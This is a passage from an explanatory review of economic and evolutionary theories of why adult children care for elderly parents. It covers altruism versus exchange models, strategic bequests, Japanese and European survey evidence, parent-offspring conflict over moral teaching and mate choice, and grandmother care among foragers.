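
In the model that Gary Becker published in 1974, an altruist is someone whose own well-being rises when another person fares better. Becker wrote mainly about parents who give to their children, but the mathematics is the same when a grown daughter gives to her mother. Economists express well-being as utility, a number that goes up as people get more of what they want. The daughter's utility might be

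*U* = ln(*c*ₖ) + *β* ln(*c*ₚ),

where *c*ₖ is what the daughter spends on herself, *c*ₚ is what her mother has to spend, and *β* is the weight the daughter gives to her mother's well-being. If *β* is zero, she is selfish.

Unlike relatedness, *β* varies among daughters and applies to the mother's welfare rather than to births. A daughter with a high *β* will give up a lot even for an 80-year-old mother, whether or not this lowers the daughter's own reproduction.

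Suppose a daughter has an income of $60,000, her mother has $15,000, and *β* is 1/2. The daughter gives money until keeping another dollar would add as much to her utility as giving it to her mother. In this example, she reaches that point when her mother spends half as much as she does. Their combined income is $75,000, so the daughter gives $10,000, leaving herself with $50,000 and her mother with $25,000.

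If the mother's pension rises by $3,000, the two have $78,000 in all. The daughter now wants her mother to have $26,000, so she gives $8,000. Under altruism, then, help falls as the parent's income rises.

Now suppose the government pays for the larger pension by taxing the daughter $3,000. The total is $75,000 again, so the daughter still wants a split of $50,000 and $25,000. She cuts her gift to $7,000, which cancels the government's transfer. This is the one-for-one prediction that if an altruist is already giving, moving a dollar from giver to receiver reduces the gift by a dollar. The prediction doesn't hold for a daughter who gives nothing, because she has no gift to cut.

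### Help as payment

Exchange models assume that the helper wants something back. In the economist Donald Cox's model, the money parents give their children is payment for services such as company and help in the house, and the price depends on what the child could otherwise earn.

For example, a mother with an income of $15,000 a year might spend a tenth of it, $1,500, on her son's help. If he expects the equivalent of $15 an hour, she gets 100 hours. If her income doubles, she can pay for 200 hours, so help rises with the parent's income instead of falling. If the son finds a better job and expects $20 an hour, $1,500 gets her only 75 hours. Instead of cash, the mother could offer to mind his children, which some evolutionary models count as a benefit to the helper's reproduction, or promise him a share of her estate.

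| Change | Altruistic child | Child who helps in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The parent's income rises | Gives less money | May give more help |
| A dollar moves from a child who gives money to the parent | Gives one dollar less | No fixed change |
| The parent has more wealth to leave, and several possible heirs | No reason to help more | Helps more |

These predictions are clearer for money than for time. A mother cannot buy her daughter's company with a bigger pension, so an altruistic daughter may visit as often as before. Much of the research measures visits and telephone calls, for which the altruism model makes no firm prediction.

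### The rotten-kid theorem

Becker also showed that a selfish child can have good reason to behave well if an altruistic parent controls enough money, a result economists call the rotten-kid theorem. For example, suppose a mother has $90,000 and her son and daughter have $30,000 each. She cares about both children as much as herself, so she gives each $20,000, and all three have $50,000.

The son, who cares only about himself, could gain $6,000 in a way that would cost his sister $12,000. If he did, the family would have $144,000 instead of $150,000. His mother would again share it equally, and he would get $48,000, which is $2,000 less than if he had left his sister alone. He would gain, however, by giving up $6,000 of earnings to manage his mother's property if this brought her an extra $12,000. The family would then have $156,000, and his share would be $52,000.

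The result depends on the mother giving her gifts after the son acts. If she gives first, he can take his $6,000 and keep it. The result also requires that she can see what he gives up and compensate him for it. If helping her takes up his weekends but doesn't reduce his income, and she shares out only the money, he alone gives up the time and gets a third of the gain.

The theorem also requires the parent to have enough money to give some to the children. A widow who lives on what her children send her has nothing to give or withhold depending on how they treat her, and the care that parents like her receive is the hardest to explain.

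### Inheritance as payment

A will lets a parent act last, after the children have chosen how to behave. Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers (1985), in *The Strategic Bequest Motive*, proposed that parents keep wealth in forms they can bequeath and make each child's share depend on how the child behaves. In the model as described by Angelini (2007), in *The Strategic Bequest Motive*, children like contact with their parents up to a certain amount and dislike it beyond that, while parents still want more. The parent commits to disinheriting any child who gives less than a set amount of attention, and can set that amount so high that the child is barely better off than with no inheritance.

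A parent's threat to disinherit a child is believable only if somebody else could inherit. Horioka, Gahramanov and colleagues (2016), in *Why Do Children Take Care of Their Elderly Parents?*, model this as a contest in which each child's share of the estate equals his or her share of the care. If two sisters each give ten hours a week, they split an estate of $80,000 equally. If one raises her care to fifteen hours, she provides 15 of the 25 hours and gets $48,000. Her sister then has a reason to match her. If she does, each gets $40,000 again, and the parent receives ten more hours of care a week for the same $80,000. An only child gets the whole estate whether he or she gives one hour a week or ten.

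Bernheim and colleagues tested the idea on American data from the Longitudinal Retirement History Survey, measuring attention by the frequency of visits and calls. In families with several children, attention rose with wealth that parents could bequeath, but not with wealth they couldn't, such as a pension that stops at death. In families with one child, neither kind of wealth made a difference. The design is clever because a comfortable pension should make a parent as pleasant to visit as savings do.

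The result did not hold up well. Perozek (1998), in *A Reexamination of the Strategic Bequest Motive*, repeated the test on a more detailed American survey from 1987. According to Horioka and colleagues, the effect of bequeathable wealth was no longer significant once she allowed for more characteristics of the children and the family, or used a fuller measure of attention. They also describe a study by Sloan and two co-authors of disabled parents, who need practical help from their children as well as contact. Richer parents in that study received slightly less care, but the difference was not significant. In a survey of the field that Horioka and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of the studies on American data supported altruism or rejected selfish exchange, while the European studies were more divided.

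Angelini's study covers 14,690 grown children in ten European countries who did not live with their parents. Contact rose with the parents' real wealth, which is mostly housing, but not with their financial wealth. She argues that a house makes a more credible promise of inheritance than a bank account, because the children can see it and the parent can't easily sell it in secret. Contact was also more frequent where the law let parents choose who inherits a larger part of their estate.

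Both findings fit the strategic model, but they have other possible explanations. Angelini predicted wealth from the parent's education and the number of rooms in the house, to separate the effect of wealth on contact from the effect of contact on wealth. This works only if neither affects contact in any other way, but a house with spare bedrooms is easier to visit with children. In her main sample the legal share varies only between countries, so its effect is hard to separate from other national differences in family life, even though she allows for broad regions. Contact also fell as the number of siblings rose, whereas rivalry for an estate should increase it. Angelini suggests that children in large families leave the visiting to each other.

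### Japanese families

The strongest support for exchange comes from Japan. Horioka and colleagues analysed a 2011 survey of 1,639 adults who had at least one sibling and at least one living parent. Of those who expected an inheritance or a large gift from their parents, 30.6% lived with them, compared with 17.75% of those who expected nothing. The figures for helping with housework were 31.6% and 20.5%. After adjusting for other factors, including the parents' age and need for care, those who expected a bequest were still nearly ten percentage points more likely to live with their parents.

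Among only children, expecting to inherit made no significant difference to whether they lived with their parents or helped in the house. Horioka and colleagues regard this contrast with children who have siblings as strong evidence for their contest model, but the sample of only children was small, so the study could have missed a real effect. The contrast could also arise if care comes before the expectation. A daughter who moves in with her mother may come to expect to inherit the house instead of her brothers, whereas an only child expects to inherit it wherever she lives. Expectation and care would then go together only in families with siblings, even if no child cared for a parent in order to inherit.

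The same survey found signs of altruism. Respondents said what share of their family income they would give to their parents if the parents had less than a third as much per head. Those willing to give 10% were about six percentage points more likely to live with a parent than those who would give nothing. Being the eldest son, who by Japanese tradition looks after the parents, had a larger effect than either motive, adding nearly fifteen points. The number of siblings had no significant effect, although the contest model predicts that each child will do more when there are more siblings to compete with.

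In earlier work on living arrangements in Japan, Wakabayashi and Horioka found no support for altruism but did find support for every other model they considered, including selfish exchange and the wish to continue a family line. For example, a daughter was more likely to live with her parents if her husband had taken her surname. The later survey may have found some altruism because it measured altruism towards parents directly.

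More recent research uses Japan's public insurance for long-term care, introduced in 2000, which pays about 90% of the cost of professional help but nothing to relatives who provide care. Horioka, Gahramanov and Tang (2024), in *The Nexus between Long-term Care Insurance, Formal Care, Informal Care, and Bequests*, found that when parents qualified for benefits, their children were less likely to be the main carer and thought an inheritance less likely. The drop in care alone would not distinguish altruism from exchange, because a loving daughter might also leave the bathing to a trained nurse. The researchers therefore rely on the change in expected inheritance, since parents who leave money out of love have no reason to leave less because a nurse has taken over.

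They conclude that Japanese parents and children are both selfish. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the calculation assumes that qualifying for benefits affects the inheritance only through the child's care. Parents qualify by being frail, and frail parents may spend their savings on care that the insurance doesn't cover. Their children would then expect to inherit less even if the parents were wholly altruistic.

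### The missing 87 cents

The best-known test of the one-for-one prediction concerns gifts in the other direction, from parents to children. *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers* (Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff, 1997) used a long-running American survey that also follows the grown children of its original families. For parents already giving money to a child, it estimated how much the gift would rise if the child had a dollar less and the parents a dollar more. Altruistic parents should give the child the whole dollar, but the estimated increase was less than 13 cents.

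This result clearly rejects Becker's model in its simple form, even though the version tested allowed for uncertainty and for people who cannot borrow. Whether the parents were altruistic is less clear. McGarry, in *Testing Parental Altruism*, showed that the prediction fails even for altruists if they use a child's current income to estimate the child's future earnings. Parents who take one bad year as a sign of more to come may hold money back for those later years.

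Altonji and Villanueva estimated that parents pass on only 2 to 3 cents of each extra dollar of lifetime resources in bequests and about 2 cents in gifts. This is hard to reconcile with strong altruism. It also fits poorly with the strategic model, because if an extra $100,000 in a parent's lifetime resources brings the children about $5,000 between them, they have little reason to compete for the favour of a slightly richer parent. These figures are averages, however, and competition may matter more in the few families with large estates.

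None of these results measures how grown children treat their old parents. A mother who passes on 13 cents of a dollar might have a son who would cut his support by a full dollar if her pension rose by a dollar, or a son who gives her nothing. The right test for filial care is whether children's gifts to their parents fall when the children are taxed to pay for the parents' pensions.

### Repayment over decades

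Children may also support their parents in return for what their parents gave them earlier. Silverstein, Conroy and colleagues (2002), in *Reciprocity in Parent–Child Relations Over the Adult Life Course*, asked whether the affection, time and money that parents gave to adolescents and young adults affected the support the parents later received, when the children reached middle age. The data covered 501 children in California over 27 years.

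Studies that follow families for many years can compare three explanations for why children support their parents. If parents' early help works like an investment, children who received more should give more back whether or not the parent becomes frail. If it works like insurance, the extra support should appear when the parent grows very old or ill. If children are altruistic, they should help regardless of what they received. The long gap between the parents' help and the children's removes the concern that the two were part of a single trade. These studies can't rule out affection as the common cause, because parents who spent a lot of time with their teenagers probably also had closer relationships with them, and attachment could produce the later help without any sense of debt.

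Silverstein, Lakomý and colleagues (2025), in *Social exchange in intergenerational relationships over the family life course*, examined support for older mothers among 470 children of the baby-boom generation. They distinguished repaying earlier help from helping in the expectation of a return, and treated both as forms of reciprocity. The distinction is useful because a son who expects nothing more from his mother may still feel that he owes her for the deposit on his first house.

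*Scoping Review*, a survey of research on transfers between generations, reports that parents who give money or practical help, or who care for grandchildren, tend to receive more from their children. Such associations arise partly because close families help each other more than distant ones do. Researchers can remove this effect by comparing the same person at different times to see whether people give more after they have received more. *Is support between parents and adult children reciprocal?*, an article in the online demography magazine N-IUSSP, draws on such research and concludes that support between the generations may not be based on reciprocity. However, comparisons over a few years would not detect adult children reciprocating care they received in childhood.

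In much of Asia, people openly describe supporting their parents as something they do in return for their upbringing. *Intergenerational support and older adults mental health in rural China* (2026) explains the Chinese "feedback" model, in which parents raise children who later support them and are in turn supported by their own children. Where rural pensions are small, money from children allows old people to stop working. An altruistic child would send money for the same reason, so the practice is consistent with both altruism and exchange. *When Love Comes at a Cost* (2025) treats Chinese grandparents' childcare as one side of an implicit contract for support in old age.

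A 2025 review of research in South Asia, *Understanding intergenerational dynamics and social support's impact on health and well-being*, found about fifteen studies that mention children giving financial support in return as their parents age. One argues that passing property to sons secures the parents' old age. The review adds that poorer young adults experience giving this support as a burden. This evidence shows that exchange is a familiar and respectable way to think about family duty in these societies. A test of motives would also have to establish whether children would stop helping if the inheritance disappeared, which these findings don't show.

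### Helping parents where the children can see

Cox and the economist Oded Stark proposed that the return for helping parents can also come from the next generation. In their account, people help their parents partly so that their own children will see it and learn to do the same. Economists call this the demonstration effect.

Suppose a woman visits her mother every week for five years, at a cost equivalent to $1,000 a year. If seeing this makes her son ten percentage points more likely to give her care worth $80,000 later, her expected return is $8,000 for the $5,000 she spent. The return is worth less to her if she discounts a benefit thirty years away. The calculation also assumes that children copy what they saw even when it no longer benefits them. A son who understood that his mother had made the visits to influence him might care for her only when his own children could see it, or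 might decide not to have children and so have no reason to set an example.

The theory predicts that people with children will help their parents more than childless people do, especially while the children live at home and can watch. Angelini found that Europeans with children were in more frequent contact with their parents, but she offers a simpler explanation, that they visit because the grandparents help with childcare. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to look at parents who are too frail to look after children but whose grandchildren could still watch them receive care.

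Related evidence suggests that families hand down habits of giving. *Bequests, Inheritances and Family Traditions* (2005) tests whether people who have inherited are more likely to leave bequests, even after allowing for the money they received. It reports that people's inclination to leave money depends on how their present wealth compares with what they inherited, as it might if they felt obliged to pass on their inheritance. This supports the idea that family examples matter, but it concerns giving to children. It also can't show that anyone set an example on purpose, as they must have if the demonstration effect was their motive.

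### What neither model explains

Most families show signs of both altruism and exchange, and the same act can serve both. A mother may leave her house to the daughter who nursed her because they had an understanding, because she was grateful, or because that daughter had given up her job and needed it most. If a widow saves in case she falls ill and then stays well, her savings become an inheritance, so a large estate doesn't prove that she was using it to encourage her children to care for her. Surveys can show whether wealth and care go together, but they seldom show what a child would have done without the wealth. On the American evidence, expected bequests explain little of the care that parents receive. They probably explain more in Japan, though the size of the effect is uncertain for the reasons above.

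The way people divide their estates fits neither model well. A parent who used a will to buy care would leave more to the child who provided it, and an altruistic parent would usually leave more to the poorer child. Yet most American parents who leave a will divide the estate equally. In one survey that Horioka and colleagues cite, only 3.1% of Americans planned to leave a larger share to a child who gave more care, compared with 29.2% of Japanese. With so few American parents planning to reward care, the threat of a smaller inheritance can hardly be the main reason their children visit.

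The altruism and exchange models also poorly explain financial help to parents. Nearly 19% of the Japanese sample gave their parents money, but neither expected bequests nor the number of siblings predicted who did. This is surprising because both models describe money transfers better than other kinds of support.

The influence of custom on eldest sons is even harder to fit into either account. An eldest son has no more reason than his brothers to love his mother, and he would have no advantage in a fair contest for her estate. He may expect the house because tradition gives it to him along with the duty to care for her. That would make the arrangement an exchange, but on terms that neither he nor his mother chose. Horioka and colleagues expect such norms to protect some parents who have nothing to leave, and public insurance to become more necessary if the norms weaken. In those families,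 care depends on whether a son accepts the duty his parents and neighbours taught him, even when another son would inherit as much for doing less.

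## Do children resist the moral values their parents teach?

An eldest son probably learns his duty to his parents from the parents themselves, and they may gain from teaching it. In the 1974 paper that explained weaning conflict, Trivers argued that selection favours parents who want their children to be more generous towards relatives than is best for the children's own fitness. If he was right, children should accept some of their parents' moral lessons and resist others.

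### How generous parents want their children to be

Suppose a girl can do something that raises her full brother's reproduction by *B* and lowers her own by *C*. She is related to him by 1/2, so selection favours her helping only if *B* > 2*C*. Her mother is related by 1/2 to both children and gains whenever *B* > *C*. If *B* is between *C* and 2*C*, the mother gains when the girl helps, even though the girl does better by not helping.

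The thresholds are further apart for a cousin. The girl is related by 1/8 to the child of her mother's full sister, so she gains only if the benefit is more than eight times the cost. Her mother is related by 1/4 to that child and by 1/2 to her daughter, so the mother gains if the benefit is more than twice the cost. The girl's father is not related to the cousin.

| Person the girl helps | Girl gains if *B* exceeds | Mother gains if *B* exceeds | Father gains if *B* exceeds |
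|---|---|---|---|
| Full brother or sister | 2*C* | *C* | *C* |
| Half-sibling with the same mother | 4*C* | *C* | never gains |
| Child of her mother's full sister | 8*C* | 2*C* | never gains |
| Child of her father's full sister | 8*C* | never gains | 2*C* |

If a girl spends a year feeding her sick maternal aunt's small son, the boy might expect to have 0.5 more children and the girl 0.1 fewer. The girl's inclusive fitness changes by 0.5/8 − 0.1 = −0.0375, so she loses. Her mother's changes by 0.5/4 − 0.1/2 = +0.075, so she gains. Her father loses 0.05 and should take his daughter's side. If the boy were her full brother, the girl would gain 0.15, and neither she nor her parents would have a reason to object.

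The same reasoning applies to selfishness. A boy who takes his sister's food does best to stop when she loses twice what he gains, but his parents do best if he stops as soon as her loss equals his gain.

### Teaching and molding

Trivers distinguished teaching, which serves the child, from molding, which serves the parent. A mother is teaching her daughter when she explains which mushrooms are poisonous, but molding her when she praises her for giving up a year to feed a cousin. Trivers expected children to welcome teaching and resist molding, and parents to present molding as teaching to reduce that resistance.

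Many moral lessons benefit both the child and the family. Honesty, for example, may win a child reliable friends and also protect the whole family's reputation. Trivers thought people too readily treat virtues such as honesty, generosity and self-denial as useful information about the local culture, and overlook that these virtues also affect how much a child gives up for the parents' other relatives.

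His argument implies that parents have little reason to teach their children to care for them in old age. An obedient twelve-year-old who minds the baby increases her mother's reproductive success, but nursing her mother forty years later does not, unless the mother then helps other descendants. Parents should therefore care more about teaching their children to help each other than to look after a helpless parent. But a broad lesson, such as always putting family first, would cover both.

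### Conscience as the parents' agent

Voland (2014), in *The biological evolution of conscience*, argues that parents' molding of their children succeeded so well that it produced conscience. Natural selection favours traits for their consequences, yet conscience often holds people to a rule when breaking it would benefit them. Other animals help their relatives without clear signs of guilt, so Voland doubts that conscience evolved simply to balance selfishness against helpfulness.

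Voland is arguing against Alexander and the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who think that conscience serves its owner. He quotes Alexander as saying that conscience teaches "how we can cheat socially without being caught". Boehm thought the most useful conscience would be strong enough to avoid disaster but flexible enough to allow small, fairly safe gains. Voland calls their view the navigator theory and his own the helper theory.

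The helper theory begins with cooperative breeding, in which mothers rely on grandmothers, aunts and older children to help raise the young. A mother can end a dispute over milk by refusing to nurse, but she can't supervise a helper for years. If the helper feels guilty whenever she neglects her duties, she doesn't need supervision. Voland adds that parents may gain from children who serve the community, for example by fighting for it or maintaining irrigation channels, even if the children are worse off.

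Selection should have favoured children who resisted their parents' moral teaching. Voland gives two reasons why they mostly gave in. Young children have to trust adults in order to learn, and they cannot yet judge whether a lesson will benefit them. They also compete for the care of relatives who could help someone else instead, so a child who promises to be a willing helper is more likely to get food and attention.

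Some of Voland's historical examples directly concern children's care for their parents. In one Swabian village in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, families kept some daughters uneducated so they would stay home and look after aged relatives. In rural Punjab, girls born second or later had a death rate 13 to 15% above the expected level, but among first-born children, boys died 32% more often. Voland infers that parents valued a first daughter as a helper. He also mentions noble families who sent daughters to convents to keep their estates whole.

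These cases show that parents sometimes sacrificed a child's prospects to the family's, but they provide little evidence about children's consciences. A woman with no schooling and no dowry may stay with her parents because she has nowhere else to go. Deaths in infancy reflect what parents did before the child was old enough to obey or resist.

Voland also compares the two theories on eight features of conscience and finds that all eight fit his own theory, while only one fits the navigator theory easily. He chose and scored the features himself, and some of the scores are doubtful. For example, he argues that a useful guide would reward good choices as well as punish bad ones, but a guide can be useful just by warning of danger, as a smoke alarm does. Rigid rules can also benefit the person who follows them. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that people whose feelings stop them from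 cheating may attract better partners than people who calculate each time whether to cheat.

If children submit because obedient children were more likely to survive, as Voland proposes, a conscience may have benefited its owner on balance, much as Alexander and Boehm supposed. Voland's theory would then differ from theirs only on whether particular lessons harm the child. Voland also relies on Alexander's claim that parents usually win, but later models of parent–offspring conflict supported this claim only under special conditions.

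Parents can sometimes get their way without relying on a child's conscience. Moya and Sear (2014), in *Intergenerational conflicts may help explain parental absence effects on reproductive timing*, modelled a parent and an adolescent who share a household with limited resources for raising babies. The adolescent is related by 1/2 both to a baby of her own and to a new full sibling, so she loses little by letting her mother go first. Her mother is related by 1/2 to her own baby but by 1/4 to a grandchild, so she has more to lose and should compete harder. The mother's advantage disappears if she has a new partner, because the adolescent is related to a half-sibling by only 1/4. If the mother's age makes her babies less likely to thrive, the advantage can pass to the daughter. In this model, a daughter who helps at home may be acting in her own genetic interest.

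The helper theory offers an explanation for care that a parent can't return. A son who follows his conscience regardless of consequences will keep nursing his father after his father has stopped being useful. But any firm sense of duty would have this effect, whether or not it evolved to serve parents.

### What children gain from believing their parents

The economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1990 that people are docile, meaning ready to learn from others without checking everything, because docility benefits them. Society can then "tax" them by adding some lessons that benefit other people. Voland borrows this argument and says that parents impose the tax, but the argument doesn't require any special conflict between parents and children.

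Suppose a child who believes what adults teach learns skills that lead to 0.5 more offspring over a lifetime, but one lesson, to put cousins first, leads to 0.1 fewer. A child who believes everything gains 0.4 offspring, and one who believes nothing gains none. A child who rejected only the lesson about cousins would gain 0.5 if telling it apart from the rest had no drawbacks. But if the effort, the mistakes and the annoyed parents together reduce the gain by more than 0.1, the child does better to accept everything. Whether children resist selectively, as Trivers proposed, therefore depends on how easily they can tell whom a lesson benefits.

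Psychologists have studied a related ability called selective trust. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic experiment. A child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. Both then name an object the child has never seen, and preschool children tend to accept the name given by the person who was right before.

*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* combined 88 experiments on children aged three to six. The children clearly favoured people who knew more, and also those with good social traits. When these traits conflicted, three-year-olds showed no preference for a knowledgeable but unpleasant person over a pleasant but less knowledgeable one, while children aged four to six preferred the knowledgeable person. According to *Development of strategic social information seeking*,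 when two people are equally knowledgeable, young children prefer the one who resembles them, for example in accent or gender.

Children can also trust adults too much. Voland cites a review by psychologists Paul Harris and Kathleen Corriveau, which found that young children gave up correct beliefs because adults contradicted them, even when the evidence was in plain view. In some other experiments, however, most four-year-olds believed what they saw over what a reliable adult told them. *Children's selective learning from others* argues that children reject some statements and some speakers from a very early age, and that culture could not pass on knowledge effectively if children believed everything.

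These findings fit the idea that children gain by learning from good teachers, but they hardly test Trivers's theory. The adults in the naming experiments gained nothing if the child learned the wrong word. A child who judges only whether a speaker is competent would still accept molding from a competent mother. *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* notes that young children may often be judging the speaker rather than the quality of the information. To resist molding, they would have to judge the lesson itself.

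The findings on attachment come closer to answering this question. In the research that Harris and Corriveau reviewed, children with secure or ambivalent (anxious) attachments were especially willing to believe their mothers. Avoidant children, whose mothers had regularly rejected their wishes, trusted their mothers no more than they trusted strangers. Children may therefore consider whether a parent has looked after their interests. But avoidant children may be less trusting in general, and the findings don't distinguish lessons that serve the child from lessons that serve the mother.

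### Whose values children end up with

If children successfully resisted all their parents' attempts to shape their values, they should end up with few values that disadvantage them. Parents and children do resemble each other, though more in some beliefs than in others. In a 1965 American survey, M. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi found a correlation of about 0.47 between the party loyalties of high school seniors and those of their parents. The resemblance was much weaker on questions of free speech.

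Parents pass on genes as well as lessons, so children's resemblance to their parents doesn't show that teaching worked. Twin studies separate the two influences by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share half of the genes that vary. In the simplest version, the genetic share of the variation is estimated by doubling the difference between the identical twins' correlation and the fraternal twins' correlation. The rest of the identical twins' correlation is attributed to the environment they shared, including their parents. If identical twins correlate at 0.62 and fraternal twins at 0.40, the genetic share is 2 × 0.22 = 44% and the shared environment accounts for 18%.

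Laura Koenig and colleagues reported these shares in 2005 for how religious adult male twins were. When the same men recalled how religious they had been while growing up, genes accounted for only 12% of the variation and the shared environment for 56%. Their memories may be wrong, but the pattern suggests that the family's influence on religion is strong in childhood and fades once children leave home.

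In *The Nurture Assumption* (1998), the American writer Judith Rich Harris argued that parents have little lasting effect on how their children behave outside the home. She thought children resemble their parents because they share genes and a community, and that they learn how to behave from other children. Her favourite evidence was that immigrants' children speak with their friends' accent rather than their parents'. Moya and Sear also question whether children learn much from their parents compared with peers and people outside the family.

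Adoption studies suggest that Harris's claim goes too far for values. In 2021, Emily Willoughby and colleagues studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over thirty. For most of the seven political attitudes they measured, parents had influenced their children through upbringing as well as genes. Harris's claim holds up better for personality and public behaviour, which it was mainly about.

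None of these results shows that children selectively resist their parents' lessons. Parents' influence could fade because children reject lessons that don't serve them, or because they marry someone with other views. Twin and adoption studies also measure only differences between families. If every parent in a town taught children to share with their brothers and every child learned to do so, the lesson would have a large effect that these studies would miss.

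### Disagreement over whom to marry

Parents and grown children can disagree about whom the child should marry. Parents have some influence over marriage in 96% of 190 hunter-gatherer societies, according to a survey cited in *The evolution of parent–offspring conflict over mate choice* (van den Berg, Fawcett and colleagues, 2013). In *Parent-offspring conflict in mate preferences*, Buunk, Park and Dubbs proposed that parents care relatively more about whether a son-in-law will provide for his family, while daughters care relatively more about signs of good genes, such as looks.

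One explanation for why parents and daughters disagree about suitors is that a woman is related to her children by 1/2, while her parents are related to them by only 1/4. Apostolou (2017), in *The Nature of Parent-Offspring Conflict over Mating*, discusses two ways this difference could lead to conflict. But van den Berg and colleagues point out that the lower relatedness makes everything about a son-in-law matter less to the parents, including his income. By itself, it gives them no reason to rank suitors differently than their daughter does.

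They think the conflict comes from what parents give their married daughters. In their model, a woman with *r* units of resources has children in proportion to *r*/(*r* + 1), so each extra unit adds less. Suppose one daughter's husband provides 0.2 units, the other's provides 0.8, and the parents have 1 unit to give. If they split it equally, the relative number of grandchildren is 0.7/1.7 + 1.3/2.3 = 0.98. If they give 0.8 to the poorer couple and 0.2 to the richer, it rises to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Parents therefore have the most grandchildren when they give more to the daughter whose husband provides less. Knowing how to find a good provider takes effort, so daughters can gain by being less choosy and letting their parents make up the difference.

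Van den Berg and colleagues simulated populations of 5,000 over 500,000 generations. When parents could influence their daughters' choice of mate but gave no resources, parents and daughters ended up with about equally strong preferences for providers (1.75 for parents and 2.05 for daughters, not a significant difference). When fathers could also decide how to divide resources, their preference rose to 3.05 and the daughters' fell to 1.16. The gap was about half as large when mothers were in control, perhaps because daughters who exploit their mothers are later exploited by their own daughters.

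The commentary *Parent-offspring conflict in mate choice* (2014) criticised the simulation, and van den Berg and colleagues rejected the criticisms. The limited evidence is a larger problem. The researchers knew of no data on whether parents compensate daughters in this way, and they say the evidence is mixed on whether parents care more about a suitor's ability to provide.

*Parent-offspring conflict over mate choice* (Bovet, Raiber and colleagues, 2018) tested preferences at a marriage market in a park in Kunming, China, where parents advertise their unmarried children. The researchers asked 313 parents and 276 young adults to choose between two invented profiles with different faces and incomes. Parents and sons strongly preferred the more attractive woman, whatever her income. Daughters chose the more attractive man more often than parents did.

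This difference was partly due to cases where the better-looking man also earned more, whereas the theory predicted that it would appear when he earned less. Of the parents looking for a son-in-law, 26% chose the man who was both plainer and poorer, compared with fewer than 5% of the young adults in the equivalent situation. Bovet and colleagues suggest that parents feared a very desirable husband would leave, which would be a different kind of conflict from the one they set out to test.

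The parents and young adults also came from different families. The parents were about 61 years old on average, and most of the young adults were university students, so age or education could explain some of the disagreement. *Parent–offspring conflict over mating in Chinese families* compared parents with children and found more disagreement with sons than with daughters, the reverse of the Kunming result.

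These studies show that parents and children often want different things in a marriage, as Trivers's theory predicts, but they don't show who benefits. A mother who warns her daughter against a handsome man may be protecting her own resources, or she may know more about marriage than her daughter does. Her advice would be molding in the first case and teaching in the second, and the daughter could reject it in either case.

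Van den Berg and colleagues also consider whether parents look for a son-in-law who will care for them in old age. They doubt that selection would often favour this preference directly, because parents who need care can rarely still reproduce. However, it could be a by-product of a general will to survive.

### How to test for selective resistance

To test Trivers's prediction, researchers would have to measure resistance separately for lessons that benefit the child and lessons that benefit relatives at the child's expense. Both kinds of lesson should require the same immediate sacrifice, because children also resist things that are good for them, such as homework and brushing their teeth. For example, a parent could urge a child to give up four tokens. In one version the child later gets twelve back, and in the other a sibling gets the twelve.

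A selfish child would also prefer the first version, so the experiment should compare full siblings with half-siblings who grew up in the same home. If tokens were equivalent to reproduction, helping would be worthwhile when the benefit exceeded twice the cost for a full sibling and four times the cost for a half-sibling, so a benefit of three times the cost would justify helping only the full sibling. Tokens are not equivalent to reproduction, so the thresholds should not be expected to fall at exactly these values. The prediction is that children will resist more when the recipient is a half-sibling, even if they are equally close to both, and that a mother will press equally for generosity in both cases if the half-siblings are both hers.

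The experiment should also vary who gives the lesson. If children judge only how trustworthy a speaker is, they should trust the advice equally whether it benefits them or a sibling. If they can recognise molding, they should trust even a reliable parent less when the parent's other children stand to gain. Children who eventually obey may still be reluctant, and researchers could detect this by measuring hesitation. Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, measured how long children hesitated over whether to go with a stranger. Researchers would also need to see what the children do when their parents aren't watching, since a child who shares only under supervision is complying without having accepted the lesson.

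## Do older parents help their families, and do the useful ones receive more care?

The claim that aged parents repay the care they receive requires that older parents raise their descendants' survival or fertility, and that children give more care to parents who can still help in this way. Evidence for the first doesn't establish the second.

### Grandmothers among foragers

The grandmother hypothesis draws heavily on fieldwork with the Hadza, foragers in northern Tanzania. They eat tubers that adults can dig up reliably but small children can't. Mothers usually gathered enough for their dependent children, but when a mother had a newborn, the grandmother fed her weaned children. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* gives this account and describes the researchers' first sample as small.

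*The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes the reported food production of Hadza grandmothers as implausibly high. It adds that grandmothers among the Ache and the Hiwi, another South American foraging people, produced little surplus compared with adult men.

Page, Dyble and colleagues (2025), in *Demography of grandmothering*, studied childcare among the Agta, who fish, hunt and gather in the northern Philippines. They watched 78 children under six for nine hours each and noted every 20 seconds who was looking after the child. Infants under two received 3% of their care from their mother's mother and 0.3% from their father's mother. Many grandmothers were dead or lived in another camp. Only 55% of the children had a living maternal grandmother, and 32% lived in the same camp as her. Most children who lived in the same camp as their maternal grandmother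 received some care from her, often demanding care such as feeding and washing.

The amount of care depended strongly on the grandmother's age.

| Grandmother's age | Number of grandmothers | Average grandchildren under 11 | Share of observations in which she cared for a given grandchild | Average caring observations, all grandchildren together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 52 | 14 | 3.1 | 17.7% | 338 |
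| 52 to 59 | 9 | 6.1 | 9.2% | 298 |
| 60 and over | 6 | 11.7 | 0.2% | 11 |

Page and colleagues describe a seven-year "helping window" that opens at about 52, when a woman's youngest child no longer depends on her, and closes at about 59, when illness and death become more likely. Their figures for total care suggest a longer window, because grandmothers under 52 gave at least as much care as those in their fifties, divided among fewer grandchildren. Total care falls sharply at about 60, though the exact size of the fall is uncertain because the oldest group included only six women.

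The study is limited evidence against the grandmother hypothesis because it counted childcare but not food, the most important help in the Hadza case, and didn't test whether children with helpful grandmothers were more likely to survive. But there are exceptions besides the Agta. Page and colleagues report that many studies find no effect of grandmothers on children, and that paternal grandmothers in particular seldom improve children's outcomes. In some matrilineal societies, child mortality is higher when the maternal grandmother is alive, apparently because she competes for the family's resources.

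They attribute much of this variation to the timing of births and deaths. Agta women have large families and keep having children until about 41, so many are still raising their own children when their first grandchildren are born. BaYaka women in Congo have smaller families and stop having children earlier, and BaYaka grandmothers provide four times as much direct care as Agta grandmothers do.

### Finnish and Canadian family records

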